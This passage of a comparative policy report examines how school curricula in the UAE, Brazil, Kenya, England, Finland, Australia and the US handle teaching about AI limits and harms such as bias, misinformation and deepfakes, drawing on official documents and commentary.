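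It is also not entirely clear that AI is a separate subject in the UAE. In May 2025 the minister, Sarah Al Amiri, said the curriculum would need no extra class time because teachers would cover it within an existing subject, Computing, Creative Design and Innovation (Hit 96.7's *UAE to introduce AI in public school curriculum*). By the start of the school year, the ministry had prepared more than 1,000 teachers for AI classes "as an independent subject", according to Middle East AI News' *UAE deploys 1,000 school teachers for AI curriculum* (2025). For 2026–27 the ministry has renamed the computing subject "Artificial Intelligence and Technology" (Ata's *UAE approves new 2026–2027 teaching plan with AI, standardised timetables*).

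The most likely explanation is that AI has gradually taken over the lesson time set aside for computing. This gives it a secure place in the timetable, which a cross-curricular aim would lack. However, ethics then has to share that time with programming and design projects, and projects tend to take up whatever time is available.

The course began in government schools only. In September 2026 the Cabinet extended it to every public and private school, and said a pilot in public schools had shown positive results (Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*). The announcement has no figures on what pupils learned. The extension is a big change for the many private schools that follow foreign curricula, such as the British or Indian ones, because they now have to fit in the Emirati AI course as well. Ata's timetable covers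 only schools that teach the national curriculum, so it doesn't show where the others will find the time.

The minister's public comments in autumn 2026 were more cautious than the original announcement. In an interview with Tes, *Why the UAE is rolling out an AI literacy curriculum* (2026), Al Amiri discussed the AI curriculum together with a reduction in screen use. At a forum in Abu Dhabi in October, the minister said that AI could not replace human interaction (Christou, 2026, *Human interaction will remain vital to learning despite rapid rise of AI*). Schools seem to be taking a similar approach. *More AI and less screen time* (Abigael and Grassi, 2026) describes teachers who use play, discussion and critical thinking to teach AI without making children more reliant on devices.

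These comments are mostly about teaching methods, and a school can cut screen time without teaching students why it matters. But AI's risks are well suited to discussion without screens, and a teacher who has to run an AI lesson without computers may well end up talking about how AI affects people.

The Cabinet also reviewed a programme to train 22,000 teachers and other educators to use AI for lesson planning, assessment and similar work. This is far more than the 1,000 who prepared to teach the subject, but the training may make teachers better users of AI without preparing them to explain its dangers. The Cabinet also plans to share the curriculum with education ministries abroad, which might let outsiders see what the "risks" in it are.

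### Brazil and Kenya

Unlike the UAE, Brazil had no national AI curriculum in late 2025, but the north-eastern state of Piauí had its own AI course. In China, Beijing and Guangdong also wrote their own courses, but with a ministry pushing all regions in the same direction. Without a national curriculum, Brazilian pupils outside Piauí had no common entitlement to learn about AI's limits or harms. Whether they were taught about these depended on the state, the school or the teacher.

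Kenya is at an earlier stage. *Kenya to Introduce AI and Digital Literacy in Schools* (Juma, 2026) reports that, with World Bank funding, consultants will work with the government for 40 weeks to develop a curriculum framework for digital skills and AI. Juma argues that pupils need to know what AI can't do, check information and recognise risks. The list is reasonable, but it comes from a journalist's case for the reform and is not yet official content. It is too early to say whether risk will get its own unit.

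Even if the consultants had started on 13 October, the day of Juma's report, they would not finish before July 2027. Kenya would then still have to turn the framework into lessons and train teachers. Juma also says success depends on access to computers and reliable internet. If these are slow to arrive, Kenya could start with the parts of AI teaching that need the least equipment, which include much of the risk content.

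## The official texts of England, now and from 2028

England is further along than Kenya. On 30 November 2026 the Department for Education published a draft of a new national curriculum, and schools are due to start teaching the final version in September 2028. Until then, the computing curriculum remains the 2013 text, which does not mention AI. The newer guidance on relationships and health covers chatbots and deepfakes, so on paper pupils currently learn about AI risk more in health lessons than in computing.

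### The computing curriculum in force

Schools have taught the current computing curriculum since 2014. The closest that the Department for Education's *National curriculum in England* (2013) comes to AI is a remark that computing gives insights into "both natural and artificial systems". It does have a statement on safety at each of the four key stages, the age bands that divide English schooling:

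- **Key stage 1 (ages 5 to 7):** use technology safely and respectfully, keep personal information private, and know where to get help with worrying content or contact online.
- **Key stage 2 (7 to 11):** recognise acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and know several ways to report concerns.
- **Key stage 3 (11 to 14):** protect one's online identity and privacy, and recognise inappropriate content, contact and conduct.
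- **Key stage 4 (14 to 16):** understand how changes in technology affect safety, including new ways to protect privacy and identity.

The first three statements mostly suit dangers that come from other people, such as a stranger who sends messages or a classmate who posts something cruel. They fit chatbots less well, because a chatbot that gives a teenager bad medical advice in a friendly tone is not a stranger making contact, and the advice may not look like inappropriate content. The key stage 4 statement is more useful because it is about changes in technology and a teacher can easily apply it to AI. It also covers all pupils, including those who don't take a computing exam.

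Some of the other statements leave room for teaching the limits of AI. At key stage 2, pupils should learn how search engines select and rank results and "be discerning in evaluating digital content". A teacher could meet the second requirement by having the class check a chatbot's answers against a reliable source. At key stage 3, pupils make digital work for an audience "with attention to trustworthiness", which could lead to a discussion of whether a poster should use AI-generated photographs. They also study "several key algorithms". The examples given, sorting and searching, are in square brackets, which means schools have no legal duty to teach them. A school could therefore include a simple learning algorithm and still follow the curriculum.

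The key stage 1 statement that programs work by "following precise and unambiguous instructions" might even make AI harder to understand. At key stage 2, children find and correct errors in programs. This is a good introduction to ordinary programming, but a chatbot's answers depend on patterns learned from data, and usually nobody wrote a rule that produced a particular false answer. A pupil who knows only about ordinary programs could reasonably assume that a programmer can fix a false answer just by finding the faulty line. Nothing later in the 2013 text corrects this assumption, since the text doesn't cover machine learning at any age.

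Schools are unlikely to change much before the new curriculum arrives. Teach Computing's *Back to school 2026* (2026) tells teachers that its widely available lesson plans still meet the current requirements, and recommends "steady refinement" over a full redesign. This is sensible advice for a department that will have to rewrite its lessons in 2028 anyway, but it means a school with no AI lessons in computing has little official reason to add any before then.

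### What the health guidance adds

The revised guidance on relationships, sex and health education, already in force, is much more specific. It covers deepfakes, AI-generated sexual images, and chatbots that simulate intimacy or give harmful advice.

These items are all AI harms, and they suit the subject because a teacher who already covers unhealthy relationships can ask why someone might prefer a chatbot that always agrees with them to a friend who doesn't. But pupils can more easily apply a warning that chatbots may give harmful advice if they also know why it happens. Otherwise they may decide that only a few badly made apps are dangerous, and trust the well-known ones. The computing curriculum has nothing on AI, so the health teacher may have to explain the technology as well, or leave it out.

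England's present arrangement provides lessons on online behaviour and wellbeing, but no matching technical lesson on AI. It therefore resembles what pupils in Singapore get if their school doesn't apply for the AI modules.

### From the 2025 review to the draft

The new curriculum began with the Curriculum and Assessment Review, an independent review for the government that reported in November 2025. Two of its recommendations matter most for risk content. One was to make citizenship compulsory so that all pupils learn media literacy, along with subjects such as law and personal finance, according to Computing at School's *Curriculum Assessment Review final report summary* (2025). The other was to clarify what pupils should learn in computing at each key stage, so that they build what BCS's *Reformed school curriculum will feature AI* calls "essential digital literacy".

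The Department for Education's *Government Response to the Curriculum and Assessment Review* (2025) came out the same month. Its subject recommendations for computing take up less than a page, so the drafters had to work out most of the detail. In an answer published on the *ICT* page of the parliamentary website Parallel Parliament, a minister promised a refreshed computing curriculum with "essential AI content" and said the government was considering how to include digital content in other subjects. What counts as "essential" could vary widely. A drafter who thinks of AI mainly as a tool for work might choose prompting and data skills, while one who thinks of teenagers' use of chatbots might choose the risks of false answers and dependence.

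Computing at School's *New computing curriculum will teach AI awareness and digital literacy* (February 2026) announced that the Department had chosen the education team at BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, to lead the computing draft. BCS, a professional body for people who work in computing, had also given evidence to the review. The announcement gives three reasons for the change: a curriculum that is too narrow, a lack of clarity about digital literacy and safe use, and the need for a stronger foundation in data and AI awareness.

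Teachers had already asked for something more specific than awareness. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *What students and teachers in England want from a computing curriculum* reports discussions in which teachers emphasised how AI systems work, including bias, training data, limitations and ethics. Teaching these topics would cover both AI limits and AI harms, and would connect them, since a pupil who understands training data can explain at least some of the bias.

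Eynon, an Oxford professor who studies education and the internet, welcomed the review but argued that schools should go further and teach pupils to shape the future of AI, not just use it passively (Eynon, 2025). Pupils who learn to use AI carefully will check whether a chatbot's answer is right, but those who also learn to influence the technology might ask what the company designed the chatbot to do and whether the school should have bought it. A curriculum that teaches only careful use makes each pupil responsible for avoiding harm, even where it would be better to change the product or the law.

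### The draft, from key stage 1 to key stage 4

The Department for Education's *The draft national curriculum in England* (2026) gives each subject its own programme of study, which sets out what schools must teach. It lists relationships, sex and health education alongside computing and English, which should make it easier for schools to see where the subjects overlap. The draft may still change, and the website that displays it is a prototype.

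The Department for Education's *Major National Curriculum overhaul* (2026) describes the new content on technology in broad terms. Pupils would learn about the opportunities and risks of new technologies, including how to spot misinformation, understand bias, and recognise how algorithms and AI-generated content affect the information they see. The content would run through all four key stages and progress from "recognising misleading content in primary to understanding bias in secondary".

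In key stages 1 and 2, the emphasis would be on misleading content. This is a reasonable place to start, because a seven-year-old can understand that a picture of a flying dog is made up, and can then ask how to tell when a fake is more believable. But misleading content and AI limits are different topics. People usually make fake photographs to fool others, whereas a chatbot can invent a fact without anyone intending to mislead the child who asked. Pupils who learn to look for a dishonest author may not think to doubt a chatbot's answer. The primary content will cover AI limits only if teachers include this kind of unintended error.

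In key stages 3 and 4, pupils would move on to bias. The Department's summary mentions it directly after misinformation but doesn't explain whose bias it means. It could mean at least three things: a newspaper that favours one party, a recommendation system that shows people more of what they already like, or a recruitment tool that marks down women because of the data it learned from. Only the last two are about AI. An English teacher could spend a lesson on the newspaper and reasonably believe that it met the requirement, so the final wording will matter a great deal.

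England's order is also slightly more cautious than Hong Kong's. Hong Kong's trial topics introduce skewed data when pupils are about ten, while English pupils would learn about bias at 11 at the earliest. The English summary only mentions bias, but the Hong Kong text attributes it to data and suggests an exercise to show this.

### Computing, citizenship and English

The Department says that digital and media literacy would be "embedded across the curriculum from English to computing and citizenship". Its summary divides the new content by age but not by subject. Given the character of each subject, the limits of AI would probably be taught in computing, misinformation in citizenship and English, and bias possibly in all three.

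**Computing** is the natural place to teach the limits of AI. *The Playful Classroom* (Gareth, 2026), a column from a schools programme run by the games industry body Ukie, says the draft takes "a sensible approach" to what AI is and how it works. The draft also gives digital literacy and creative making a separate strand, alongside programming, algorithms and systems. This would raise the status of safe use, which the 2013 text lists last at every key stage, where a teacher short of time can easily treat it as an afterthought. A full strand is harder to skip, though creative projects could still take up much of its time, as design projects might in the UAE's course.

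Pupils can learn that an AI system finds patterns in examples, and train one to recognise cats, without learning how such systems fail. The teachers the Raspberry Pi Foundation heard from wanted limitations taught explicitly, and requiring this in the final text would be the safer choice.

**Citizenship** would become statutory from primary school onwards and has the clearest connection to misinformation. The aims in the Department for Education's *Citizenship* include "making sense of the changing media and information landscape". Pupils would also weigh up evidence, create and use different media, and discuss topical political questions. The overview doesn't mention AI, so a teacher could cover the media landscape through newspapers and social media alone.

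The draft aims also include the concepts of power, accountability, rights and justice. These concepts suit questions about AI that computing lessons tend to leave out. Suppose a council uses software to decide which families get help, and it wrongly rejects one. A computing class can study why the software made the mistake, while a citizenship class can discuss whether the council, the software company or an official should be held responsible, and how the family could appeal. The aims would allow this lesson but don't require it, and a teacher could illustrate accountability just as well with ministers and elections.

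Citizenship is also the subject closest to what Eynon wanted. Under its draft aims, pupils would take action with others on issues in their school or community, which could include a campaign about the AI tools their school uses.

**English** has an advantage over the other two subjects because pupils study it throughout their schooling and take public exams in it. Even a small amount of media literacy in English could therefore reach a lot of pupils. It would probably cover how texts persuade and mislead, which applies fairly well to AI-generated writing. A class might compare a confident but false chatbot answer with a cautious and correct encyclopedia entry, and work out why the chatbot answer sounds more convincing. But English teachers have no particular training in how the technology works, so they would probably rely on the computing department to explain why the answer was false.

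The draft therefore depends on coordination between three subjects. If English covers chatbot answers in Year 7 and computing covers machine learning in Year 9, pupils will study the problem with those answers two years before they learn what causes it. Critics of South Korea's curriculum found a similar disconnect between primary and middle school within one subject, and this is likely to be harder to avoid across three.

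### The proposed GCSE in Computing

The government also plans to replace the GCSE in Computer Science, an optional exam course for 14- to 16-year-olds, with a broader GCSE in Computing from September 2029. Students would take a common core and then either Digital Creativity or Data Analysis, which includes judging whether results are valid, reliable or biased (Zhang, 2026, *A new focus on data in GCSEs*). This material is useful preparation for understanding biased AI, but only pupils who choose the GCSE and then Data Analysis would study it in full.

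### The timetable

The public can comment on the draft until 7 February 2027, according to the Department for Education's *Education for all* (2026). The consultation covers the programmes of study for all subjects and the content of a first group of GCSEs, including computing. The government intends to publish the final curriculum in summer 2027.

The minister's answer had promised a consultation in summer 2026, so the draft came out a few months late. The start date is still September 2028. Schools should have about a year between the final text and the first lessons. In that time they would need to write or buy new materials for every subject, which will limit the attention they can give to AI.

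Many current pupils will miss the new content. Someone who started Year 10 in September 2026 will finish key stage 4 in summer 2028, just before the new curriculum begins. A pupil in Year 9 at that time could get at most one year of it, during their GCSE year. These pupils had access to chatbots for most of secondary school, and the health guidance will be the main official text on AI that applies to them.

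The GCSE starts a year later. If schools teach it over the usual two years, the first students will sit the exam in summer 2031.

### Which schools the new text will bind

The national curriculum covers pupils aged about 5 to 16 (House of Commons Library, *The school curriculum in England*, 2025). The final statements on AI will be a legal requirement from the start in schools that local authorities maintain.

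If academies' new duty to teach the national curriculum takes full effect by September 2028, the new content will apply to nearly all state schools. If the duty is delayed, academies could still choose whether to teach that content. Private schools will remain free to set their own curriculum in either case.

The duty matters more for computing and citizenship than for English. Academies have strong reasons to teach English whatever the law requires, because their pupils will take exams in it. They have less reason to find time for citizenship in primary school, where it has no exam and would be a new requirement.

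### Early reactions

In early December 2026 the draft was less than a week old, and the first responses were mostly about things other than AI risk. Organisations tended to welcome the part closest to their own work. Zhang, who writes for a research data service, was most excited about data analysis, and Gareth, in a column for the games industry, celebrated digital creativity.

The column also describes technology as "only ever a tool", which fits badly with the health guidance. Many computing teachers would probably agree with the description, and it usefully reminds pupils that people are responsible for what they do with AI. But a teenager who confides in a chatbot every night isn't using it the way they use a spreadsheet, and the company behind it may have designed it to encourage attachment. If computing teachers present AI as a neutral tool while health teachers warn about fake intimacy,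 pupils will get two different accounts of the same product.

Swailes (2026), an independent education consultant writing in *A new National Curriculum*, is more doubtful about the draft as a whole. Swailes welcomes much of it, including the plan to cut unnecessary content, but warns that covering a topic is not the same as learning it. Swailes's main concern is how the ambitions will work in classrooms for the youngest children. Swailes was not writing about AI, but the concern applies quite well to the plan to start teaching about technology's risks at key stage 1. Five-year-olds who are still learning to read can't do much to check a source, and a school could easily count "misleading content" as covered after a single story about a trick photograph.

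The Education Secretary, Lucy Powell, had answered this kind of worry in general terms the day before, saying that the new curriculum "creates more time for mastery and strong foundations". It is hard to judge whether that is true for digital literacy, because the draft adds content there.

Before the draft appeared, students and teachers in the Raspberry Pi Foundation's discussions agreed strongly that the reform would succeed only with matching investment in teaching. According to the minister's answer, the government is continuing to invest in the National Centre for Computing Education. The centre supports computing teachers, so this would not help the citizenship and English teachers who would share the new content. The Department will publish a summary of the responses after the consultation closes in February.

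## The official texts of Finland and Australia, where AI risk is spread across subjects

England's draft divides its new content on technology among three subjects. Finland goes further. It has no separate computing subject in grades 1 to 9 and makes teachers of every subject responsible for digital skills. Australia has a digital technologies subject but also relies on mathematics and on general skills that all teachers are supposed to develop in their pupils. In both countries a pupil could learn about AI risk in almost any lesson, which makes it hard to say who has to teach it.

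### Finland's core curriculum

The Finnish National Agency for Education (EDUFI, or Opetushallitus in Finnish) issues a core curriculum for pupils aged about 7 to 16. It binds the bodies that run schools, mostly municipalities, and each of them writes a local curriculum based on it. The current text dates from 2014. Opetushallitus' *Muutosmääräys/Perusopetuksen opetussuunnitelman perusteiden 2014 muuttaminen* (2025) amended two of its general chapters, and local curricula had to reflect the changes by 1 August 2026.

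The core curriculum has seven cross-curricular aims, known as transversal competences. Three of them matter most for AI risk:

- **Multiliteracy** is the ability to interpret, produce and judge texts. "Text" includes images, sound and numbers, so a deepfake is a text and so is a chatbot's answer.
- **ICT competence** covers how information technology works, its safe and responsible use, and its use for research and communication. Pupils should also come to understand the technology's possibilities and risks in a global world.
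- **Taking care of oneself and everyday skills** includes the effects of technology, ethical questions about its use, the protection of privacy and a critical view of advertising.

None of these descriptions mentions AI. Teachers have good reasons to cover it, but a school can meet the aims without it. For example, the description of ICT competence mentions ergonomics specifically but does not specify the "risks", so teachers choose which ones to cover.

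Hannula (2026), of the University of Helsinki's education faculty, writes in *CT, DS, and AI in Finland* that AI is "not in the curriculum (yet)". This seems to contradict NewsNation's *Finland adds AI literacy to teach students to detect fake news*, which reports that Finland has added AI literacy to its curriculum for children as young as three. The most likely explanation is that NewsNation uses "curriculum" to mean what schools and nurseries teach, since local authorities can add AI without waiting for the national text. In August 2025, Euronews reported that Finland was still working out how to fit AI in (Euronews, 2025). Nina Penttinen of EDUFI told Euronews that students need to understand how AI works but also to produce texts without it.

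In Finland, every subject has to work toward the cross-curricular aims. Leppänen and Skantsi (2025), in *Learning in Context Digital Education in Finland*, list 20 core subjects, from mother tongue to home economics, and say that multiliteracy and digital competence are "integrated in all subjects". Computing is not one of the 20 subjects, and according to Hannula, programming is part of mathematics.

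The core curriculum sets out the cross-curricular aims in more detail for each group of grades, and every subject's description has to show which of them its own aims support. A history teacher can therefore see that work on interpreting sources counts towards multiliteracy. But any sources count, so a class that compares two accounts of a war meets the aim as fully as one that examines a faked video of a politician.

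### Finland's competence descriptions and AI recommendations

EDUFI has also published national descriptions of digital competence, which give teachers more detail but don't add legal duties. EDUFI's poster *Lapsilla ja nuorilla on oikeus digitaaliseen osaamiseen* (2023) divides them into ICT skills, media literacy and programming. Media literacy includes interpreting and evaluating media. AI fits most naturally under "programmed environments", the part of programming that covers the automated systems pupils meet in daily life.

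Municipalities turn the descriptions into something closer to a lesson plan. Porvoo based its "digital path" on them to support teachers and make the curriculum's aims concrete, according to the city's *Digistigen i Borgå*. The version that applies from August 2026 has a separate set of descriptions for AI (Porvoo, 2026). In Tampere's *6. luokan tavoitteet* (2024), sixth-graders start to use AI critically and responsibly. Tampere Universities' *TVT-osaaminen ja digitaidot* begins in grades 1 and 2, when pupils learn, with guidance, what AI is and where they can find it.

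Other places have done the opposite. Hannula gives a complete ban on AI as an example of a local decision. Teachers can still discuss AI under a ban, but they can't use the easiest demonstration, which is to let pupils find a mistake in a chatbot's answer.

In March 2025 Finland's education ministry and EDUFI published national recommendations on AI, which apply from early childhood education to adult education. They combine legal obligations with non-binding advice, according to Eurydice's *National reforms in general school education* (2026). The obligations come from laws such as the EU AI Act and data protection rules, which bind schools regardless of the recommendations. A second part gives background material. EDUFI circulated an early version of it, covering what AI is and its biases, for comment in autumn 2024 (Cedefop).

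Opetushallitus' *Koulutuksen järjestäjän suositukset* contains the eight recommendations for the bodies that run schools. Three of them are about risk:

- Staff and learners should get enough training in the responsible use of AI.
- Schools' governing bodies should consider the risks of relying on AI too much or using it uncritically.
- They should require suppliers to provide a reliable analysis of bias and false inferences in an AI system, preferably well before anyone uses it.

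The last of these could protect pupils from discrimination, but it isn't curriculum content, since pupils don't need to know that the analysis exists. It may also be hard to carry out. In its comments on the draft, the city of Turku noted that AI suppliers are typically large global companies and asked what a single municipality could demand from them. Turku also wanted a clearer explanation of "AI literacy" for learners of different ages. This request matters more for teaching, because a teacher of seven-year-olds can do little with a term that also has to cover adults.

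In Opetushallitus' release *Tekoälysuositukset varhaiskasvatukseen, opetukseen ja koulutukseen on julkaistu*, the education minister, Anders Adlercreutz, said that the core curricula oblige schools to teach the use of new technologies. This is the strongest official statement that schools must teach about AI. On this reading, the 2014 text covers AI without naming it. But a duty to teach the use of a technology need not include teaching its risks.

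Leppänen and Skantsi's list of what to teach is broader and includes how AI works, fact checking, rights and responsibilities, and awareness of the effects of using AI. Leppänen is a senior adviser at EDUFI, so the list is probably a good guide to what the agency wants. However, it is a slide in a presentation, and no municipality has to follow it.

### The revisions of 2025 to 2027

EDUFI amended the cross-curricular aims in December 2025 to promote a physically active way of life, because parliament had added this to the Basic Education Act. The amendment did not add AI to the aims. A further amendment took effect on 1 August 2026. According to a notice from the northern municipality of Simo, it concerns the teaching of mother tongue and of Finnish and Swedish as second languages.

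A much larger revision may follow. The Finnish Government's bill *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi perusopetuslain muuttamisesta* (2026) proposes to reduce and clarify the aims and content of each subject and to define the minimum that pupils must know before they move up a year. EDUFI would issue the new core curriculum by 31 October 2027, according to a parliamentary record from the Eduskunta.

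The bill is mainly about basic skills. The ministry and EDUFI consulted teachers and principals in autumn 2025 and received 4,190 responses. In the open answers, many respondents wanted clear minimum requirements, especially in mother tongue, mathematics and English. Some said that a child who can't read properly should not move on to third grade.

This could be bad for teaching about AI risk, since drafters who have to shorten every subject may not want to add a new topic. The bill would also have teachers assess pupils against the aims of individual subjects. Because pupils can fail mathematics but not multiliteracy, schools under pressure to meet the minimum would have another reason to give the cross-curricular aims lower priority. But a revision of every subject is also the best opportunity since 2014 to name AI in one of them.

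### Australia's Version 9

Version 9 of the Australian Curriculum runs from Foundation, the first year of school, to Year 10, and has three dimensions. Learning areas contain subjects, such as Mathematics and Digital Technologies. General capabilities, such as Digital Literacy and Ethical Understanding, are skills that pupils develop through all subjects, much like Finland's transversal competences. Cross-curriculum priorities are three themes: Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander histories and cultures, Australia's engagement with Asia, and sustainability.

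The Australian Curriculum has an official page on AI, *Understand this Curriculum connection*. It shows teachers where existing content touches on AI, under three headings: how AI works, types of AI, and responsible use. It adds nothing to what schools must teach. For each stage of schooling, the page links to a document that matches these headings to individual content descriptions, which state what teachers should cover. Teachers who want to know what is compulsory can start with those documents.

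According to the page, the explicit AI content is in Mathematics and Technologies. Digital Technologies treats AI as a digital system made of data and algorithms, and includes privacy and security. Mathematics covers the probability and statistics behind AI's predictions. Other subjects, such as Science, mention AI in "elaborations", which are optional examples for teachers.

The Australian Curriculum covers most of the social side of AI risk through its general capabilities. Under Ethical Understanding, pupils consider bias, equity, and the rights and responsibilities of the people involved. Digital Literacy covers the protection of personal data and the ownership of work made with AI. Critical and Creative Thinking includes questioning an AI system's answers for bias and reliability.

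Some of the links have little to do with risk. In one example, a Year 7 geography class studying water management uses AI tools to look at how services are distributed, and the pupils might learn nothing about AI itself.

### The harms on Australia's AI page

The page names far more harms than Finland's core curriculum. Some of the page's summaries for each stage describe what students do, while others describe what they "may" explore. This table matches the main harms to the nearest content.

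| Harm | Nearest content | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss of privacy** | Years 3–4: identify risks to personal data. Years 7–8: manage a digital footprint | Firm |
| **Job losses and environmental damage** | Years 7–8: evaluate the advantages and disadvantages of AI and other new technologies | Firm, but the teacher chooses the disadvantages |
| **Discrimination by predictive algorithms** | Years 5–6: chance and fairness. Years 7–8: sampling | The mathematics is firm and the link to AI is optional |
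| **Fake or misleading content** | Years 5–6: evaluate chatbots' answers | Optional |
| **Manipulation by algorithms or deceptive design** | Years 5–6: consider whom a technology is for and what its designers intended | Optional |
| **Misuse of Indigenous culture and data** | A cross-curriculum priority, with no set year | Depends on the teacher |

Privacy has the best support, probably because it was already part of computing lessons before chatbots appeared. Deepfakes have some of the weakest support, although the Australian page mentions AI-generated image-based bullying and abuse. England covers this in health and relationships lessons, but the Australian page describes only Mathematics and Digital Technologies in any detail, and neither subject is an obvious place to discuss bullying.

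However, the page warns that people will become less and less able to detect fakes through critical thinking alone. Hong Kong's primary lesson makes the same point.

It also includes a harm that schools can cause. Students who are learning English often write more formally than their classmates, and AI systems may wrongly flag their work as copied. A class could discuss this while looking at the school's own rules.

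For a teacher who wants official backing, the most useful line is the one on evaluating AI's advantages and disadvantages in Years 7 and 8, because it mentions AI by name and applies while the subject is still compulsory. In Years 9 and 10, students explore AI further only if they choose a technology subject, so many will have their last computing lesson at about 14.

### How the states adapt the text

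Australia's states and territories run the schools and decide how to use the national curriculum. New South Wales writes its own syllabuses, while Victoria and Western Australia publish their own versions of the curriculum. A state can reword a content description, move it to another year or give different examples. A teacher who follows the links on the national page may therefore find wording that isn't in their own syllabus.

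The state and territory documents listed on the Australian Curriculum page are mostly about using AI rather than learning about it. New South Wales has guidelines on the use of generative AI, Victoria has a policy for government schools, and the Australian Capital Territory has guides to academic integrity. The Northern Territory relies on South Australia's rules for senior assessments. The entry for Tasmania still lists resources as due in 2024, so other parts of the page may also be out of date, including its division of AI into narrow, general and superintelligent stages.

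There is also a national framework for generative AI in schools, separate from the curriculum. Most of its six principles concern how schools choose and use AI tools, but one of its 25 guiding statements is that students learn how the tools work, "including their potential limitations and biases". Because the framework is guidance for schools, this statement does not have the force of a content description.

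### Following one harm from the text to a lesson

Biased automated decisions are a good test of both curricula, because pupils need some mathematics to understand the cause and some ethics to judge the result. Suppose a company has hired 40 of every 100 men who applied, but 10 of every 100 equally qualified women. It then trains software on these decisions to score new applicants. If the software copies the pattern, it gives a man a 40% chance of being hired and an equally qualified woman a 10% chance.

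A class of 13-year-olds can do this arithmetic. They can then consider whether the company could solve the problem by hiding each applicant's sex from the software. This might not work, because the software could pick up other clues, such as the name of a girls' school. The lesson could end with a discussion of who is responsible and how a rejected applicant could complain.

Finnish teachers can teach a lesson about biased decisions without programming, and they have suitable material for it. The University of Eastern Finland (2026) has developed activities in which pupils explore training data and exploit a model's weaknesses to make it misclassify something. It also has a game for younger children about data collection and profiling.

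In Finland, the topic could drop out at five points on the way to this lesson:

1. **The core curriculum.** It covers the risks of technology and ethical questions about its use, but does not name AI, bias or automated decisions in the relevant aims.
2. **The local curriculum.** A municipality can add AI, but may describe it as something pupils use. Tampere's aim of critical and responsible use fits chatbots well. It fits hiring software less well, because the applicant never uses the software that rejects them.
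3. **The choice of subject.** A mathematics teacher could explain the percentages and a social studies teacher could explain discrimination. Each can reasonably leave the topic to the other.
4. **The teacher's plan.** Finnish teachers choose their own methods and materials. One who wants to teach about AI might well prefer deepfakes, which are easier to show on a screen.
5. **Assessment.** According to Hannula, teachers assess pupils themselves in these grades, and AI presumably plays little part in it. Nobody would notice from the results that a class had missed the topic.

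Voluntary material could help with the third and fourth points. Faktabaari, a Finnish fact-checking organisation, has written descriptions of AI skills for every level of education, based on the AILit Framework. In its *Tekoälystä tukiälyksi* (2026), pupils in grades 3 to 6 train a simple model and work out why it makes mistakes. In grades 7 to 9 they learn about unrepresentative data and how it affects different groups. Only the descriptions for general upper secondary school mention algorithmic discrimination by name. Those for vocational students cover biased data but not discrimination, although these students may start applying for jobs sooner.

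The topic has a stronger start in Australia, where the official page names discrimination in policing, healthcare and recruitment. The first risk is that teachers never read that page, because most plan from their state's syllabus, which might not mention the connection.

The next risk, bias, comes up in mathematics. In Years 5 and 6, pupils "may investigate" bias and fairness when they study probability. In Years 7 and 8, they learn about random and non-random sampling, which is close to the cause of the problem in the hiring example. They "can" also investigate how AI systems make decisions about sampling and why bias needs correcting. But a teacher can cover all the mathematics pupils need on sampling with a survey of favourite sports, without mentioning AI.

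The clearest statement of AI risk is for the end of Year 10, when students are expected to recognise how bias affects the fairness and accuracy of AI systems. Many have dropped Digital Technologies by then. Students who learn about bias only in mathematics may not reach the ethical questions, such as whether a person should review the software's decisions. Those questions fall mainly under Ethical Understanding, which has no lessons of its own.

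Judging by the official texts, an Australian pupil is therefore more likely than a Finnish one to learn why the hiring software is unfair. The Australian text includes a compulsory topic that explains much of the cause and an official page that connects this topic to the harm, while a Finnish pupil depends more on having one interested teacher.

### A separate subject or all subjects

The main argument for a separate subject is that somebody is responsible for teaching it. A teacher who skips the unit "When AI Gets It Wrong" in India's new AI module knows they have skipped it, whereas a Finnish teacher can leave out AI bias without skipping any particular unit.

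Some evidence suggests that shared responsibility works badly in Finland. Hannula says that technology often gets little attention and time in basic education. A paper from the city of Kouvola cites an education ministry study which found that digital competence varies among staff and learners, and that this makes it harder for pupils to develop equally. But neither source compares Finland with a country that has a separate subject. Municipalities' freedom could also cause the variation, in which case a separate subject might not remove it.

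The usual objection to separate courses is that they miss many pupils because they are often optional, as in South Korea's high schools and in Australia from Year 9. A course meant for everyone can also be short, as in Hong Kong. The objection about reach doesn't apply to the UAE's course, which covers every age group.

Supporters of spreading AI risk across subjects also argue that the content fits into what those subjects already teach. Faktabaari says that teaching AI literacy is a way of carrying out the curriculum rather than an extra task, because the cross-curricular aims already include critical thinking, multiliteracy and civic skills. The University of Eastern Finland's view that programming is "not a prerequisite for AI literacy" also supports their argument, since it means that history or health teachers don't have to wait for a computing specialist.

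Faktabaari's argument shows that Finnish teachers are allowed to cover AI risk under the current text, and perhaps that they should, but it doesn't show that they will. The aims date from 2014, and schools met them for years before most pupils had used a chatbot.

Spreading AI risk across subjects also doesn't guarantee that every pupil learns about it. Suppose a pupil has ten teachers, and each has a 10% chance of covering biased decisions in a given year. If the teachers decide independently, the chance that none of them covers it is 0.9^10, or about 35%. About a quarter of pupils would hear about it from two or more teachers. A single teacher with an 80% chance of covering the topic would reach more pupils and repeat less. These numbers are invented, but gaps and repetition are a real problem wherever teachers don't coordinate.

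Coordination would solve many of the problems of spreading AI risk across subjects, and the need for it appears in both countries' documents. EDUFI says that schools can achieve the shared aims only through planned cooperation and evaluation. According to the Australian page, learning about AI should be sequential. One teacher can easily arrange this within one course, but ten teachers need a plan and somebody with the time to check it.

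The best arrangement is probably to give each important topic to one compulsory subject and let the others build on it. Australia is close to doing this for biased AI decisions. If the Years 7 and 8 content on sampling required an AI example, every mathematics teacher would have to cover how sampling relates to biased decisions, and no school would need a new subject. The topic might still get only one lesson, and the teacher might know less about discrimination than about sampling. In Finland, EDUFI could do the same in mathematics or social studies when it rewrites the subject aims.

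## Laws and standards in the US states

Unlike Australia, the United States has no national curriculum for its states to adapt. Progress on AI education has therefore depended on state education departments and school districts, with help from non-profits and companies, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

AI risk can reach American classrooms by several routes:

- **State laws** can name a topic that schools must cover, or order the education department to write standards for it.
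- **Content standards** can include statements on AI, usually in computer science.
- **Graduation requirements** list the courses that pupils must complete to finish high school.
- **District choices** settle which courses a school runs, who teaches them and with what materials.

A law or a set of standards alone is often not enough. A statement about biased data in a state's computer science standards does not reach pupils whose school has no computer science course. According to CSET, nearly 60% of US high schools offered at least one such course around the 2023–24 school year.

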